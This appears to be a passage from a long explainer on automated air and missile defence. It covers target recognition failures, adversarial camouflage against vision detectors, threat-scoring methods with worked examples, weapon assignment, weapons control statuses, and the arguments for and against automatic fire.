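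The department places the burst during the Silkworm attack. Parken (2023), in *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*, places it during a second alert that afternoon, when there was no missile. In this version, the Gloucester had already left, and the destroyer HMS Exeter mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a missile launch and warned the other ships. The Missouri fired chaff, which fell between it and the Jarrett, and the Jarrett's gun locked on to the cloud. Parken relies partly on a blog for this sequence, so the timing remains uncertain.

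The two accounts also leave open whether the gun was broken, and the department gives no cause for the malfunction. A gun that locks on to a strong radar reflection while in automatic mode may be working as designed in a situation its designers had not provided for. In that case there would be nothing to repair, and the remedy would be to change the gun's targeting rules or to take it out of automatic mode when a friendly ship is about to fire chaff.

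### Patterns designed against a detector

Researchers can also design adversarial patterns, which are surface patterns adjusted mathematically until a detector's score for the object falls. In *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), one such pattern on a vehicle cut the average precision of YOLOv3, a widely used detector from 2018, from 89.6 to 2.9 on a scale of 100. These figures are averages over several viewing angles and kinds of weather and light. Older patterns were much weaker. Two left the average precision at about 63, and a third left it at 87.

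A fall to 2.9 is far larger than anything branches or netting achieved in the TNO photographs, but those photographs showed real camouflaged vehicles. Tests of adversarial patterns often rely on edited or simulated images, where the pattern never fades, creases or gathers mud. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), for example, checked whether its patterns still worked in other places by pasting the vehicles into new backgrounds. It also ran physical experiments with a projector, which involve real light and surfaces but are still less realistic than testing a painted vehicle in the field.

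The 2025 study found that detectors perform worse at long range, but the pattern can also become less effective because its fine detail blurs. Fog and rain can hide the pattern too. The largest effects in digital tests are therefore a poor guide to what a vehicle crew could expect. A pattern that defeats one detector may also be less effective against another, or against radar.

### Several sensors

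A pattern designed to fool a camera doesn't affect a microphone, which is the basic argument for using several kinds of sensor. *Securing the Skies* (2025), a survey of counter-drone methods, includes one set of tests scored from 0 to 1, where both misses and false alarms lower the score. A thermal camera scored 0.61 to 0.88 depending on distance, an ordinary camera 0.69 to 0.86, and a microphone about 0.93. Combining the sensors reduced false alarms. The survey also describes a system in which radar and cameras together did better than cameras alone, but its data are not public, so others can't easily check the result.

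How much a second sensor helps also depends on the rule for combining the two sensors' results. Suppose two sensors each detect 90 per cent of drones and wrongly flag 5 per cent of birds as drones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Drones caught | Birds wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% |
| One alarm is enough | 99% | 9.75% |

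Requiring two sensors to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but roughly doubles the misses, and an attacker can escape detection by deceiving either sensor. If an alarm from one sensor is enough, a decoy needs to register as a target on only one of them.

### Refusing to label unfamiliar objects

A recogniser could also leave an object unnamed when the object differs too much from the training images. Shaya proposes a simple version for radar. The system always has a record of the viewing angle, so it could compare that angle with the nearest training angle for each vehicle type and pass the image to an analyst when the gap is large. The study did not test this rule, which would not help with unfamiliar terrain or camouflage.

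More general methods give each image a score for strangeness, but new conditions can also make that score less reliable. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) tested this kind of software in industrial inspection, where it looks for faulty products. The test measured how reliably faulty items scored higher than normal ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When the images came from a mixture of altered conditions, such as darker pictures, one detector lost 30 points and another 34.

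The two detectors lost performance for different reasons. The first had mostly lost the ability to separate faulty from normal items, even within a single condition. Most of the second's loss occurred because all its scores shifted with the conditions, which a separate calibration for each condition could correct. A weapon's crew would need to know which of these problems the weapon had, and factory results provide only limited evidence of that.

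Withholding fire from every object the system can't identify is also dangerous in combat. A new type of enemy missile will be unfamiliar to the system, so the newest threats will get through most easily. Passing the object to a person avoids this only if the person has time to look at it.

### Better training and harder tests

Engineers can instead add the missing conditions to the training pictures. Stein and colleagues used image-generating software to paint camouflage on to ordinary photographs of vehicles. When these made up a quarter of the training set, the score on real camouflage rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering 44 per cent of the loss. Performance on uncamouflaged vehicles held steady. Laying black bars over the vehicles raised the score to 62.6, so much of the gain came from practice with partly hidden objects. The method did worst on multi-spectral camouflage, which the software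 could not draw convincingly until the team gave it real examples. This defence therefore cannot work fully until someone knows what the enemy's camouflage looks like.

A hard enough test can stop a bad recogniser from reaching a weapon. The radar images of the 40 civilian vehicle types show how much the choice of test matters. The standard test divides them at random into training and test sets, and Shaya got 90.8 per cent accuracy that way. Dividing the same images by location, so that the test ground was new, gave the 22.8 per cent in the table above. The second network also had fewer images to learn from, though it did very well on familiar ground. A buyer who saw only the first figure would not know that accuracy could be so low on new ground. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced these images, notes that most radar collections of this kind come from simple scenes.

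A field test of target recognition must cover who owns an object as well as what type it is. On 26 February 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone near Fort Hancock, Texas. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, according to lawmakers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026). A joint statement by the agencies involved confirmed the engagement. Even a camera system that recognised drones perfectly would not have shown whose drone it was.

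The following month, the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to test anti-drone lasers in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). By September, military officials credited a laser at the border with destroying 11 drones in less than two weeks (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*). That count is some evidence of the laser's power to destroy drones, but judging recognition would also require knowing how many of the 11 were hostile and how many hostile drones the crews left alone.

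## How is a threat score calculated?

The threat score ranks tracks in the order a crew should deal with them, which correct labels alone cannot do when, for example, six tracks are all labelled unknown. Most methods calculate the score from capability and intent. Capability is fairly easy to estimate once the system has classified an aircraft, because reference data list the weapons that type can carry and their range. The software estimates intent from indirect signs, which are assumed to differ between attackers and harmless aircraft.

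### Measurable stand-ins

The table lists common stand-ins, usually called cues. The "defended asset" is whatever the weapon protects, such as a ship, an airfield or a bridge.

| Cue | Raises the score when | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The aircraft is fast | Airliners cruise as fast as many missiles |
| Altitude | It is low or descending | It is landing |
| Heading | It points at the defended asset | The asset lies on the way home |
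| Closest point of approach | The aircraft will pass close by | An air route runs overhead |
| Time to reach the asset | It is short | Any fast aircraft nearby has a short time |
| IFF reply | No valid reply arrives | The transponder is off or broken |
| Radar emissions | The signal matches an enemy type, or a radar that guides weapons | An ally flies the same type |
| Origin | The aircraft came from a hostile country | Airliners take off there too |
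| Position in an air corridor | It is outside any known civil route | The pilot is avoiding a storm |

Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, a report for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, puts the distance-related cues into a third group, proximity. The most useful of them is the closest point of approach, where the aircraft would pass nearest to the asset if neither changed course or speed. If **p** is the aircraft's position relative to the asset and **v** is its relative velocity:

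- time to closest approach = −(**p** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²
- distance at closest approach = |**p** + **v** × time to closest approach|

If an aircraft is 30 kilometres east and 40 kilometres north of a stationary ship and flies due south at 250 metres per second, it will pass 30 kilometres from the ship in 160 seconds. Hammond's estimate of the time before a hit assumes that the aircraft flies to that point, then turns hard and heads for the ship, which takes another 120 seconds, for a total of 280. But a pilot who turned now would have only 50 kilometres to cover and could arrive in about 200 seconds. *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes a more cautious estimate, which assumes that the aircraft immediately makes its sharpest possible turn and then flies at the defended asset as fast as it can.

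Heading can mislead in a similar way. One of their measures is the cosine of the angle between the aircraft's course and the direction of the asset, so an aircraft flying straight at the asset scores 1 and one flying directly away scores -1, or 0 if negative values are set to 0. The aircraft in the example above starts at 0.8. It scores 0 at its closest point, although the pilot could then reach the ship in two minutes.

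### What experienced crews looked at

In the late 1980s, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook a harmless aircraft for an attacker, and the frigate USS Stark failed to identify a real one. The US Navy then paid for research on how its crews judge threats. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarizes a series of these studies and presents a model based on them.

The participants were Navy personnel with an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles aboard Aegis warships. The researchers analysed how they went about the task, then ran experiments on how particular cues, including conflicting ones, changed their threat ratings. This work produced a list of 18 cues, each weighted by how often participants used it and how early they turned to it. Participants typically used between six and 13. The six with the most weight were, in order:

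1. origin
2. IFF
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. distance from a civil air route
6. radar emissions

Speed, heading and closest approach are not among the top six factors, so a formula that uses only the flight path leaves out most of what these crews relied on.

Participants seem to have begun with a guess at the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner. The guess came with expectations, which the researchers call a template: the cues to check, a normal range for each, and a starting threat rating. The closer the aircraft came to the template, the lower its rating. The model follows the same procedure on a scale from 1 to 7:

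1. It compares the six main cues with the template.
2. Each value moves the rating up or down. An unexpected value also reduces the template's "fit" by that cue's weight.
3. If all six values are as expected, the model stops. Otherwise it checks the template's remaining cues until the fit is back to 100 per cent or no cues are left.

The researchers took the size of each step from participants' judgements. Near a coast, for instance, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating, while 500 knots adds 1.8, nine times as much. But 500 knots is a normal cruising speed for an airliner, so the model depends on other cues to bring an airliner's rating down.

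Participants in the studies showed no sign of changing templates when the data conflicted with their first guess. They fitted the conflicting value into their existing template, and in about 36 per cent of such cases they offered an explanation for it. A single unexpected value in one of the six main cues could still change the threat rating. A model that works this way may be easy for crews to follow, but it could also reproduce their habit of sticking to a wrong first guess.

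The researchers tested the model on data from one of the experiments by comparing its ratings with those of 17 experienced participants. The correlation was 0.708, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so it accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings. The model's ratings also fell within the spread of the participants' own. The reported significance level (p = 0.022) would fit a comparison of only about ten data points, if the researchers used the usual test. The data came from the same research programme as the model, which makes the test less independent. The test also measured agreement with people, who can be wrong, so if the participants all overrated returning fighters, a model that did the same would do well.

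### Threshold rules

A threshold rule compares a measurement with a limit and gives a yes or no. Roux and van Vuuren propose such rules as the lowest of three tiers that run in parallel. The limit can be fixed, such as the edge of a prohibited zone, or based on the aircraft's own earlier measurements. If an aircraft has averaged 230 metres per second with a standard deviation of 5, a rule set at three standard deviations would flag speeds above 245 or below 215.

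These rules require little knowledge of the enemy, and an operator can see at once which one has been triggered. But they can't rank two flagged aircraft. Hammond also objects that yes-or-no rules are poorly suited to uncertain data. With a limit of 10 kilometres for closest approach, a rule would flag an aircraft at 9.9 and ignore one at 10.1, even if the radar's error is larger than the difference between them.

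A slightly different rule is to take the closest threat first. Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, call this typical of older rule-based air-defence systems. They treat the shortest distance and the shortest time to impact as equivalent under simplified assumptions, but the two can produce different rankings. A drone 10 kilometres away at 50 metres per second arrives in 200 seconds, while a cruise missile 30 kilometres away at 250 metres per second arrives in 120, so the missile is more urgent even though it is farther away.

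### Weighted sums: a worked example

A weighted sum scales each cue to a number from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight and adds the results. Without scaling, it would add quantities in different units, such as metres and metres per second, and the total would be meaningless. Roux and van Vuuren say this error is common in the military domain.

The numbers below are invented. The column headings give the weights, and a ship's system raises an alarm when the score reaches 0.75. For identification, 0 means IFF has returned a reply consistent with a friendly or civil aircraft, and 1 means it has not.

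| Track | Speed (0.2) | Altitude (0.2) | Closest approach (0.3) | Identification (0.3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea-skimming missile | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Returning fighter | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Airliner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

For the fighter, the sum is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.51.

If the ship's own IFF equipment then fails, the fighter's last value changes from 0 to 1 and its score rises to 0.81, above the alarm line, even though the aircraft has done nothing different. The airliner's score rises to 0.54 for the same reason. The missile's score stays at 0.96 because it wasn't replying before the failure either.

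The designers could have handled the missing reply differently:

| Treatment of the missing reply | Missile | Fighter | Airliner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as fully hostile (1) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Count it as halfway (0.5) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| Drop the cue and rescale the other weights | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Either alternative keeps the missile above the line and the fighter below it, though at 0.73 the fighter is only just below. Both require the software to detect that the equipment has failed. The design by Roux and van Vuuren is similar to the last row. If the altitude data are too poor, for example, the software leaves out the calculations that need altitude in that cycle. A score can then jump because part of the formula is missing, and the operator needs to see that this is why.

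Adding cues together also lets low values offset high ones. An unidentified attack drone on a collision course might get 1 for both closest approach and identification, but only 0.1 for speed and 0.5 for altitude. Its overall score would be 0.72, too low to raise an alarm, although the friendly fighter raised one with a score of 0.81.

When a battery defends several places, an aircraft's overall threat score can also hide a likely attack on one of them. Roux and van Vuuren weight the aircraft's score against each asset by the asset's importance, then add the results. If an airfield has a weight of 0.7 and a bridge 0.3, an aircraft that scores 0.2 against the airfield and 0.9 against the bridge gets a moderate overall score of 0.41.

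Still, a weighted sum is easy to explain if the display shows how much each factor contributes. For the fighter, it would show that the entire 0.30 increase came from identification.

### Bayesian and evidential networks

A Bayesian network links cues and conclusions by probabilities. In an example by Hammond, a target has a 0.9 probability of being capable of an attack. The probability of hostile intent is 0.7 if it is capable and 0.2 if it isn't. The chance that it is a threat depends on both:

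| Capable? | Hostile intent? | Probability of this combination | Chance that it is a threat | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 1.0 | 0.630 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.027 |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.661, or a 66 per cent chance that the target is a threat. When a cue is missing, the network averages over its possible values. This requires someone to supply a probability for every starting point and every link.

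The top tier of the design by Roux and van Vuuren also uses probabilities. Roughly, it multiplies the chance that an aircraft will attack an asset, the chance that the attack will hit, and the chance that a hit will put the asset out of action. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, the score is 0.12. The full version adds these products across the possible combinations of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, so it needs detailed knowledge of the enemy's weapons and habits. Roux and van Vuuren concede that this is hard to get, so their design keeps the simpler tiers running.

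An evidential network, which uses a method called Dempster-Shafer theory, can leave part of the belief open. In one of Hammond's rules, the absence of an IFF reply gives only 10 to 30 per cent confidence that an aircraft is not friendly. This range becomes a belief of 0.1 in "not friendly", 0.7 in "friendly" and 0.2 in "either". To get an ordinary probability for a decision, the software divides each open share equally among the possibilities it covers:

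probability of an outcome = sum, over all sets that contain it, of (belief in the set ÷ number of outcomes in the set)

The probability of "not friendly" is therefore 0.1 + 0.2 ÷ 2 = 0.2. If the invented ship used 0.2 as its identification value for any silent track, the fighter would score 0.57 after the IFF failure and would no longer cause a false alarm. But the missile would score 0.72 and also fall below the alarm line. The designers would have to lower the line to about 0.65 to separate the two again.

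Converting the result to a probability also loses the method's main advantage. When Hammond gave an evidential network no information, it assigned each of its 11 threat levels the same probability, 0.0909. The average threat level was therefore 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. An officer who saw only "5" could not tell a complete lack of evidence from good evidence of a medium threat.

Networks can also contain simple sums. The network in that test, an earlier air-defence model that Hammond reworked, adds capability to hostile intent. It scores hostile intent by giving one point each for evasive manoeuvres, countermeasures, a state of war and not being a friend, and two points for an active fire-control radar. Every track gets the point for war, so each aircraft's score includes something like an alert state, and all the scores can rise when war breaks out even if no aircraft changes how it is flying.

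Hammond's prototype is meant to give a threat lower priority if shooting at it might endanger friendly forces nearby. This is sensible for choosing a target, but an operator might read the low priority as low danger.

| Method | What it needs | Missing data | Can an operator see why the score changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold rules | A limit for each measurement | The rule can't run, or uses a default | Yes, a named rule has been triggered |
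| Weighted sum | A scale and a weight for each cue | Default value, or rescaled weights | Yes, if the display shows each cue's share |
| Bayesian network | Probabilities for every starting point and link | Averages over the possible values | With difficulty, since one change can spread through several links |
| Evidential network | Rules with ranges of confidence | Leaves belief open | With more difficulty, because the mathematics is more complex |

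Hammond considers evidential networks more realistic than Bayesian ones because they can represent ignorance. That is a reasonable argument about how to describe evidence, but it doesn't show that a crew using an evidential network would make fewer mistakes.

### How the score affects the choice of weapon

Once the tracks have scores, the software can use them to decide which weapons to propose. The mathematical problem goes back to work by Flood and Manne in 1957, and Ahuja and colleagues published the version with weighted threats in 2003. Lötter, Nieuwoudt and van Vuuren (2013), in *A multiobjective approach towards weapon assignment in a ground-based air defence environment*, state it as follows:

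minimise ∑ⱼ Bⱼ × ∏ᵢ (qᵢⱼ)^(xᵢⱼ)

- *i* is the number of a weapon and *j* is the number of a threat.
- Bⱼ is the priority of eliminating threat *j*, typically its threat score.
- qᵢⱼ is the probability that threat *j* survives one shot from weapon *i*, which is 1 minus the hit probability.
- xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns weapon *i* to threat *j*, and 0 if it does not.
- ∏ᵢ multiplies the survival probabilities for all the weapons assigned to one threat. A weapon that is not assigned contributes a factor of 1, because any positive number to the power of 0 is 1.
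- ∑ⱼ adds up the results for all threats.

Each weapon can engage only one threat at a time, and the formula assumes that the shots succeed or fail independently.

Suppose the invented ship has two interceptors ready, each with a 70 per cent chance of hitting either the missile or the fighter. While IFF works, the fighter is labelled "friend" and stays off the list. The ship fires both interceptors at the missile, whose chance of survival is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

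After the failure, the fighter joins the list as an unknown with a score of 0.81. The software compares two plans:

- both interceptors at the missile: 0.96 × 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90
- one at each: 0.96 × 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 = 0.53

The system chooses the option with the lower sum, so it proposes firing one interceptor at each target. If the crew accepts, one wrong score will have given the friendly fighter a 70 per cent chance of being hit and raised the missile's chance of survival from 9 to 30 per cent.

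This calculation doesn't use the alarm line. With these hit probabilities, any second track on the list that scores above 0.29 would draw an interceptor away from the missile. The airliner, at 0.54, would do so if the fighter were absent. Designers therefore can't rely on the alarm line alone to keep harmless tracks out of the proposals.

Lötter and colleagues applied the formula, along with a second aim of keeping ammunition costs down, to a simulated attack by five aircraft on two assets. Two of the aircraft are decoys that fly straight over the assets at high altitude. The other three are attackers, which approach on courses that at first miss the assets. Lötter and colleagues assumed the threat scores rather than calculating them. At an early stage, the decoys score 0.91 and 0.92, while the attackers score between 0.04 and 0.06. The plan that uses the most weapons has three fired, all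 at the decoys, at a cost of about two million rand.

The scores did not divert any weapons from the real attackers at that moment, because no weapon could have hit them yet. The decoys become a greater problem a minute later, when the attackers score 0.91 or more but the decoys still score about 0.95, and the largest plan assigns two launchers to the decoys. Sixteen seconds after that, one of these launchers has a 70 per cent chance of hitting an attacker. The model treats each stage separately and makes all weapons available again every time, which Lötter and colleagues call unrealistic. A real launcher might still be engaging a decoy, or be empty.

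### Simulation and combat data

In simulations, Starý and colleagues compared the closest-threat-first rule with a weighted sum of hit probability, remaining time and cost. The weighted sum scores each pairing of a weapon with a threat. Each run had 20 threats and 15 weapons, with 150 runs for each set of weights. With balanced weights, the weighted sum raised the expected number of kills by about 11 per cent, from 5.9 to 6.5, so an average of 13.5 of the 20 threats still got through.

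The hit probabilities and other parameters were generic, so the size of the gain depends on the researchers' assumptions. They describe their checks as a test of logic and computation, not "a validation against operational firing data". Hammond likewise warns against inferring anything from the naval prototype's results until someone has validated the code. The Navy model has been compared with people's ratings, but that comparison doesn't show whether its scores match what real aircraft went on to do.

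None of these works reports a test against recorded combat. The earlier review by Roux and van Vuuren notes that the inner workings of these systems are typically secret, so navies and manufacturers may have done such tests in private. A test would require recordings of real tracks and reliable knowledge of what each aircraft was doing. If a crew shoots down an unknown aircraft, investigators may never learn whether its pilot meant to attack.

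Real attacks are also rare. Even if a model gave high scores to all ten attackers in a set of recordings, its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

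## What allows a high threat score to become a shot?

In the last example, a friendly fighter's threat score rose to 0.81 because the ship's IFF equipment had failed. A score like that moves the track up the crew's list and may put an interceptor into the proposed plan, but it doesn't launch anything. A shot also depends on several orders and settings, any one of which can block it.

| Condition | Who usually sets it | How it can block a shot |
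|---|---|---|
| Weapons control status | Air-defence commander | The order covers only confirmed enemies, and the track is unknown |
| Rules of engagement | Governments and senior commanders | The aircraft has shown no hostile act or intent |
| Engagement mode | Ship's captain or battery's officers | The weapon needs consent, and nobody gives it |
| Launcher readiness | The crew, within what the machine state allows | The launcher is empty or a safety switch is on |
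| Preset criteria | Designers, or the crew beforehand | The track is slower than the rule's limit |

Rules of engagement are orders that define when a force may use its weapons. US rules let a unit defend itself against a hostile act or against hostile intent, which means the threat of an imminent attack.

The table omits the alert state because a warning of attack does not by itself permit anyone to fire. The alert state matters because it leads commanders to change the other settings.

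### Warnings and weapons control status

US doctrine has three weapons control statuses. Commanders set the status separately from the air defence warning, which runs from white (attack unlikely) through yellow (attack probable) to red (attack imminent or under way).

| Weapons control status | The unit may fire at |
|---|---|
| Free | Anything that it has not positively identified as friendly |
| Tight | Only what it has positively identified as hostile |
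| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a formal order |

Naval forces call the "hold" status "safe", which distinguishes it from "hold fire", an emergency order to stop an engagement already under way.

"Free" lets a crew fire at any aircraft not identified as friendly, while "tight" lets it fire only at aircraft identified as hostile. In the earlier example of 1,000 aircraft, 990 are friendly and 10 are hostile, and about 50 of the friendly ones fail to answer IFF. If IFF is the only evidence, "free" permits fire at all 60 aircraft that don't answer, and five in six of them are friendly. Suppose that under "tight" the crew finds positive signs of an enemy for six of the ten hostile aircraft and wrongly finds them for one friendly aircraft. It may then fire at those seven, while the other four attackers keep coming until they do something that identifies them.

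Even under "hold", a crew may fire in self-defence. If the screen labels a friendly jet as a missile diving at the battery, the crew can therefore fire under any status and believe it is obeying its orders.

### The same track under a higher alert

Suppose an unknown aircraft is 40 kilometres from an airbase, flying steadily towards it and not responding to IFF. Its course, speed and threat score are the same in every row below.

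| Warning | Status | Engagement mode | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Tight | Consent required | The crew calls the pilot by radio and asks neighbouring units |
| Red | Tight | Consent required | The crew also readies launchers, but may not fire |
| Red | Free | Consent required | The crew may fire if an operator approves |
| Red | Free | Automatic | The weapon fires if the track meets the preset criteria |

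Part of this change is reasonable, because a larger share of unknown aircraft are hostile during an attack. But commanders can move from the first row to the last without anyone learning anything about this aircraft.

An alert can also change how the software detects and scores threats. The network that Hammond reworked gives every track a point during a state of war, and crews can make detection rules more sensitive when they expect an attack. In March 2018 Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, launched a salvo of interceptors at machine-gun bullets fired from Gaza, although no rocket was in the air. The Israeli army attributed the launches to the system's sensitivity settings.

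Lowering the alert is usually harder than raising it. In US doctrine, the area air defence commander sets the warning for the whole region, and a subordinate can declare a higher warning for a smaller area but not a lower one. A subordinate can also tighten the weapons control status but needs permission to loosen it. The first rule protects against surprise and the second against friendly fire. If a battery's officers think a red warning is out of date, they can still restrict their own fire further, but the warning stays red until headquarters changes it. If the radio link is down, the old orders stay in force.

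Announcing an all-clear too early is also dangerous. The drone that killed six US soldiers at Port Shuaiba arrived about 20 minutes after the loudspeaker announced the all-clear.

### Modes in four systems

Navies and manufacturers keep much of the detail secret, and public accounts of Aegis disagree on the number and names of its modes, but the broad outlines are well known.

| System and mode | What starts a shot | What stops it |
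|---|---|---|
| Aegis, with consent | An operator orders fire after the computer has prepared the engagement | The operator withholds the order, or the crew turns a switch that disables firing |
| Aegis, automatic | A track meets rules that the crew entered beforehand | An operator breaks off the engagement, or the crew turns the switch |
| Phalanx, manual | An operator presses the fire control once the gun has a target | The operator doesn't press it |
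| Phalanx, automatic | An object closes on the ship within set limits of speed and course | An operator presses "hold fire", or the object no longer meets the limits |
| Iron Dome | The computer predicts an impact in a protected area, and a soldier normally approves | The predicted impact is on open ground, or the soldier refuses |
| Trophy | The computer predicts that a rocket will hit the vehicle | The rocket is going to miss, or the crew has switched the system off |

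The Aegis crew's rules, called doctrine statements, combine cues such as speed, height, distance, bearing and IFF. A captain can prepare a narrow rule, say for fast objects approaching below 50 metres from one direction, and require human consent before firing on anything else. This moves human judgement earlier, to when the officers writing the rule have hours to think about it but don't know which aircraft will later fit it.

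Phalanx uses simpler tests, broadly whether the object is approaching, whether its speed is within the set range and whether it could hit the ship. By most public descriptions, the gun does not check IFF. A friendly jet flying at the ship fast enough could therefore pass these tests, so its safety depends on the crew's choice of mode and on orders that keep pilots away from the ship.

Trophy, an Israeli vehicle protection system, has the least time to respond and the narrowest task, and it fires without anyone approving the shot. A wrong or badly timed shot mainly endangers soldiers walking beside the vehicle, so the important decision is when to have the system on.

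Stopping an engagement does not always stop weapons that have already been fired. In US fire orders, "cease fire" stops new launches but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also includes destroying those missiles where the equipment allows it. Bullets can't be recalled after firing. Phalanx fires up to 75 rounds a second, so if an operator takes two seconds to press the button that stops the gun, it can fire up to 150 rounds in that time.

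### Ninety seconds or thirty

A radar can't see over the horizon. For a radar 19 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 5 metres, the rule of thumb is:

distance in kilometres = 4.12 × (√19 + √5) ≈ 27

A missile seen at 27 kilometres arrives in 90 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second and in 30 seconds at 900. The crew doesn't get all of that time. In this example, the ship must destroy the missile at least 3 kilometres away, and its interceptor averages 900 metres per second. These figures and the other times are invented but plausible.

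| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to impact | 90 s | 30 s |
| Last 3 kilometres, too close to intercept | −10 s | −3.3 s |
| Interceptor's flight | −3.3 s | −3.3 s |
| Forming and classifying the track | −10 s | −10 s |
| Preparing the launcher | −5 s | −5 s |
| Left for a decision | about 62 s | about 8 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the time to decide to less than a seventh of what it was, because tracking and launching take as long as before.

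The difference is greater still if the crew wants time for a second shot. If it takes five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit and five more to prepare another, the crew can take about 44 seconds to decide on the first shot against the slow missile and still have time for a second. To get two chances at the fast missile, the crew would have to fire two interceptors at once. Even if the crew fired the first immediately, it would meet the missile 22.5 seconds after detection, and the second would be ready at 32.5 seconds, 2.5 seconds after the missile hit the ship.

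The number of missiles matters as much as their speed. An officer who needs five seconds per target could deal with 12 slow missiles in 62 seconds, or one fast missile in eight seconds.

Detecting a missile from farther away changes these figures more than deciding faster does. If an aircraft or another ship detects the fast missile at 60 kilometres and shares a good track, the crew gains almost 37 seconds.

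### The argument over automatic fire

The case for automatic fire begins with the risk that a person will be too slow to approve a shot. If eight seconds are left and a person needs ten, requiring consent leaves the ship undefended, and its crew may have no other protection. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, which was meant for such an attack, was in standby and never fired. In July 2006 a missile from Lebanon struck the Israeli corvette Hanit and killed four. The ship's automatic defences, also meant for such an attack, were off.

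An operator's consent may also add little judgement, since someone who relies on the same machine's display can hardly consult anyone else in eight seconds. Officers who write a firing rule the day before have time to consult lawyers, study air routes and test the rule on recordings. Consent also doesn't prevent every mistake. In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down a US A-6 towing a practice target, after an officer ordered the ship's Phalanx gun to fire while the aircraft was still within range. Both crew members survived.

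For a rocket half a second from a tank, the only alternative to automatic fire is no defence.

The objection to firing without human approval is that when there is too little time to approve a shot, there is also too little time to discover that the label is wrong. A wrong label can also create the urgency, because a friendly jet that is going to pass overhead requires no quick decision until the software labels it a missile. If ten ships run the same software, a faulty rule can cause the same mistake on all of them, whereas a tired officer's mistake is not copied to other ships.

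Defenders of automatic fire reply that limits on place, time and target type can contain the risk. Suppose 12 harmless aircraft an hour cross the area that a weapon covers, and its rule wrongly accepts one in 100 of them as a target. If the crew left the weapon in automatic mode for a full day, it would fire at about three of them. If the crew used automatic mode for only 20 minutes, the expected number would be 0.04, or one wrong shot in 25 such periods.

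This reply is stronger for short-range weapons than for long-range ones. A gun that reaches 2 kilometres covers about 13 square kilometres, which pilots can avoid. A missile battery that reaches 70 kilometres covers about 15,400 square kilometres, including the routes friendly aircraft use to return. Patriot's automatic mode raised this problem in 2003. Limits on target type help only if the target is labelled correctly, and limits on time work only if the crew knows when the attack will come, which the crews of the Stark and the Hanit did not know.

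Automatic fire is therefore easiest to defend when the weapon's reach is short, nothing else nearby moves like its targets, and there is no time for a person to consent. The case is much weaker with 62 seconds left, because a crew could use half of that time for a radio call and still fire.

### Armed drones and ground robots

A drone that looks for targets over enemy territory lacks most of those limits. It may search a wide area for an hour, and the vehicles and people it targets closely resemble others that are not targets.

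The best-documented automatic function in the war in Ukraine is terminal guidance. The operator picks a target on a video link and locks on to it, and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. Under the US definitions, such a drone is semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. It can still lose that target and lock on to something else when nobody can stop it.

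Armed ground robots in the war in Ukraine have mostly been remote-controlled. A Ukrainian brigade announced in July 2025 that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any infantry involved, but people were steering the machines. "Unmanned" in such reports means that no soldier was on the spot, and readers can infer little from it about who chose the target.

Claims of fully automatic selection are harder to check. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from a party to the war and is based on recovered hardware. Even if the drone can select targets, that does not prove that a particular strike happened without an operator. Makers have a commercial reason to advertise autonomy, and a video of a drone's last seconds may look the same whether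 a person or a program was flying it. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, lists Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where weapons with autonomous functions have caused concern, and adds that the degree of autonomy varies.

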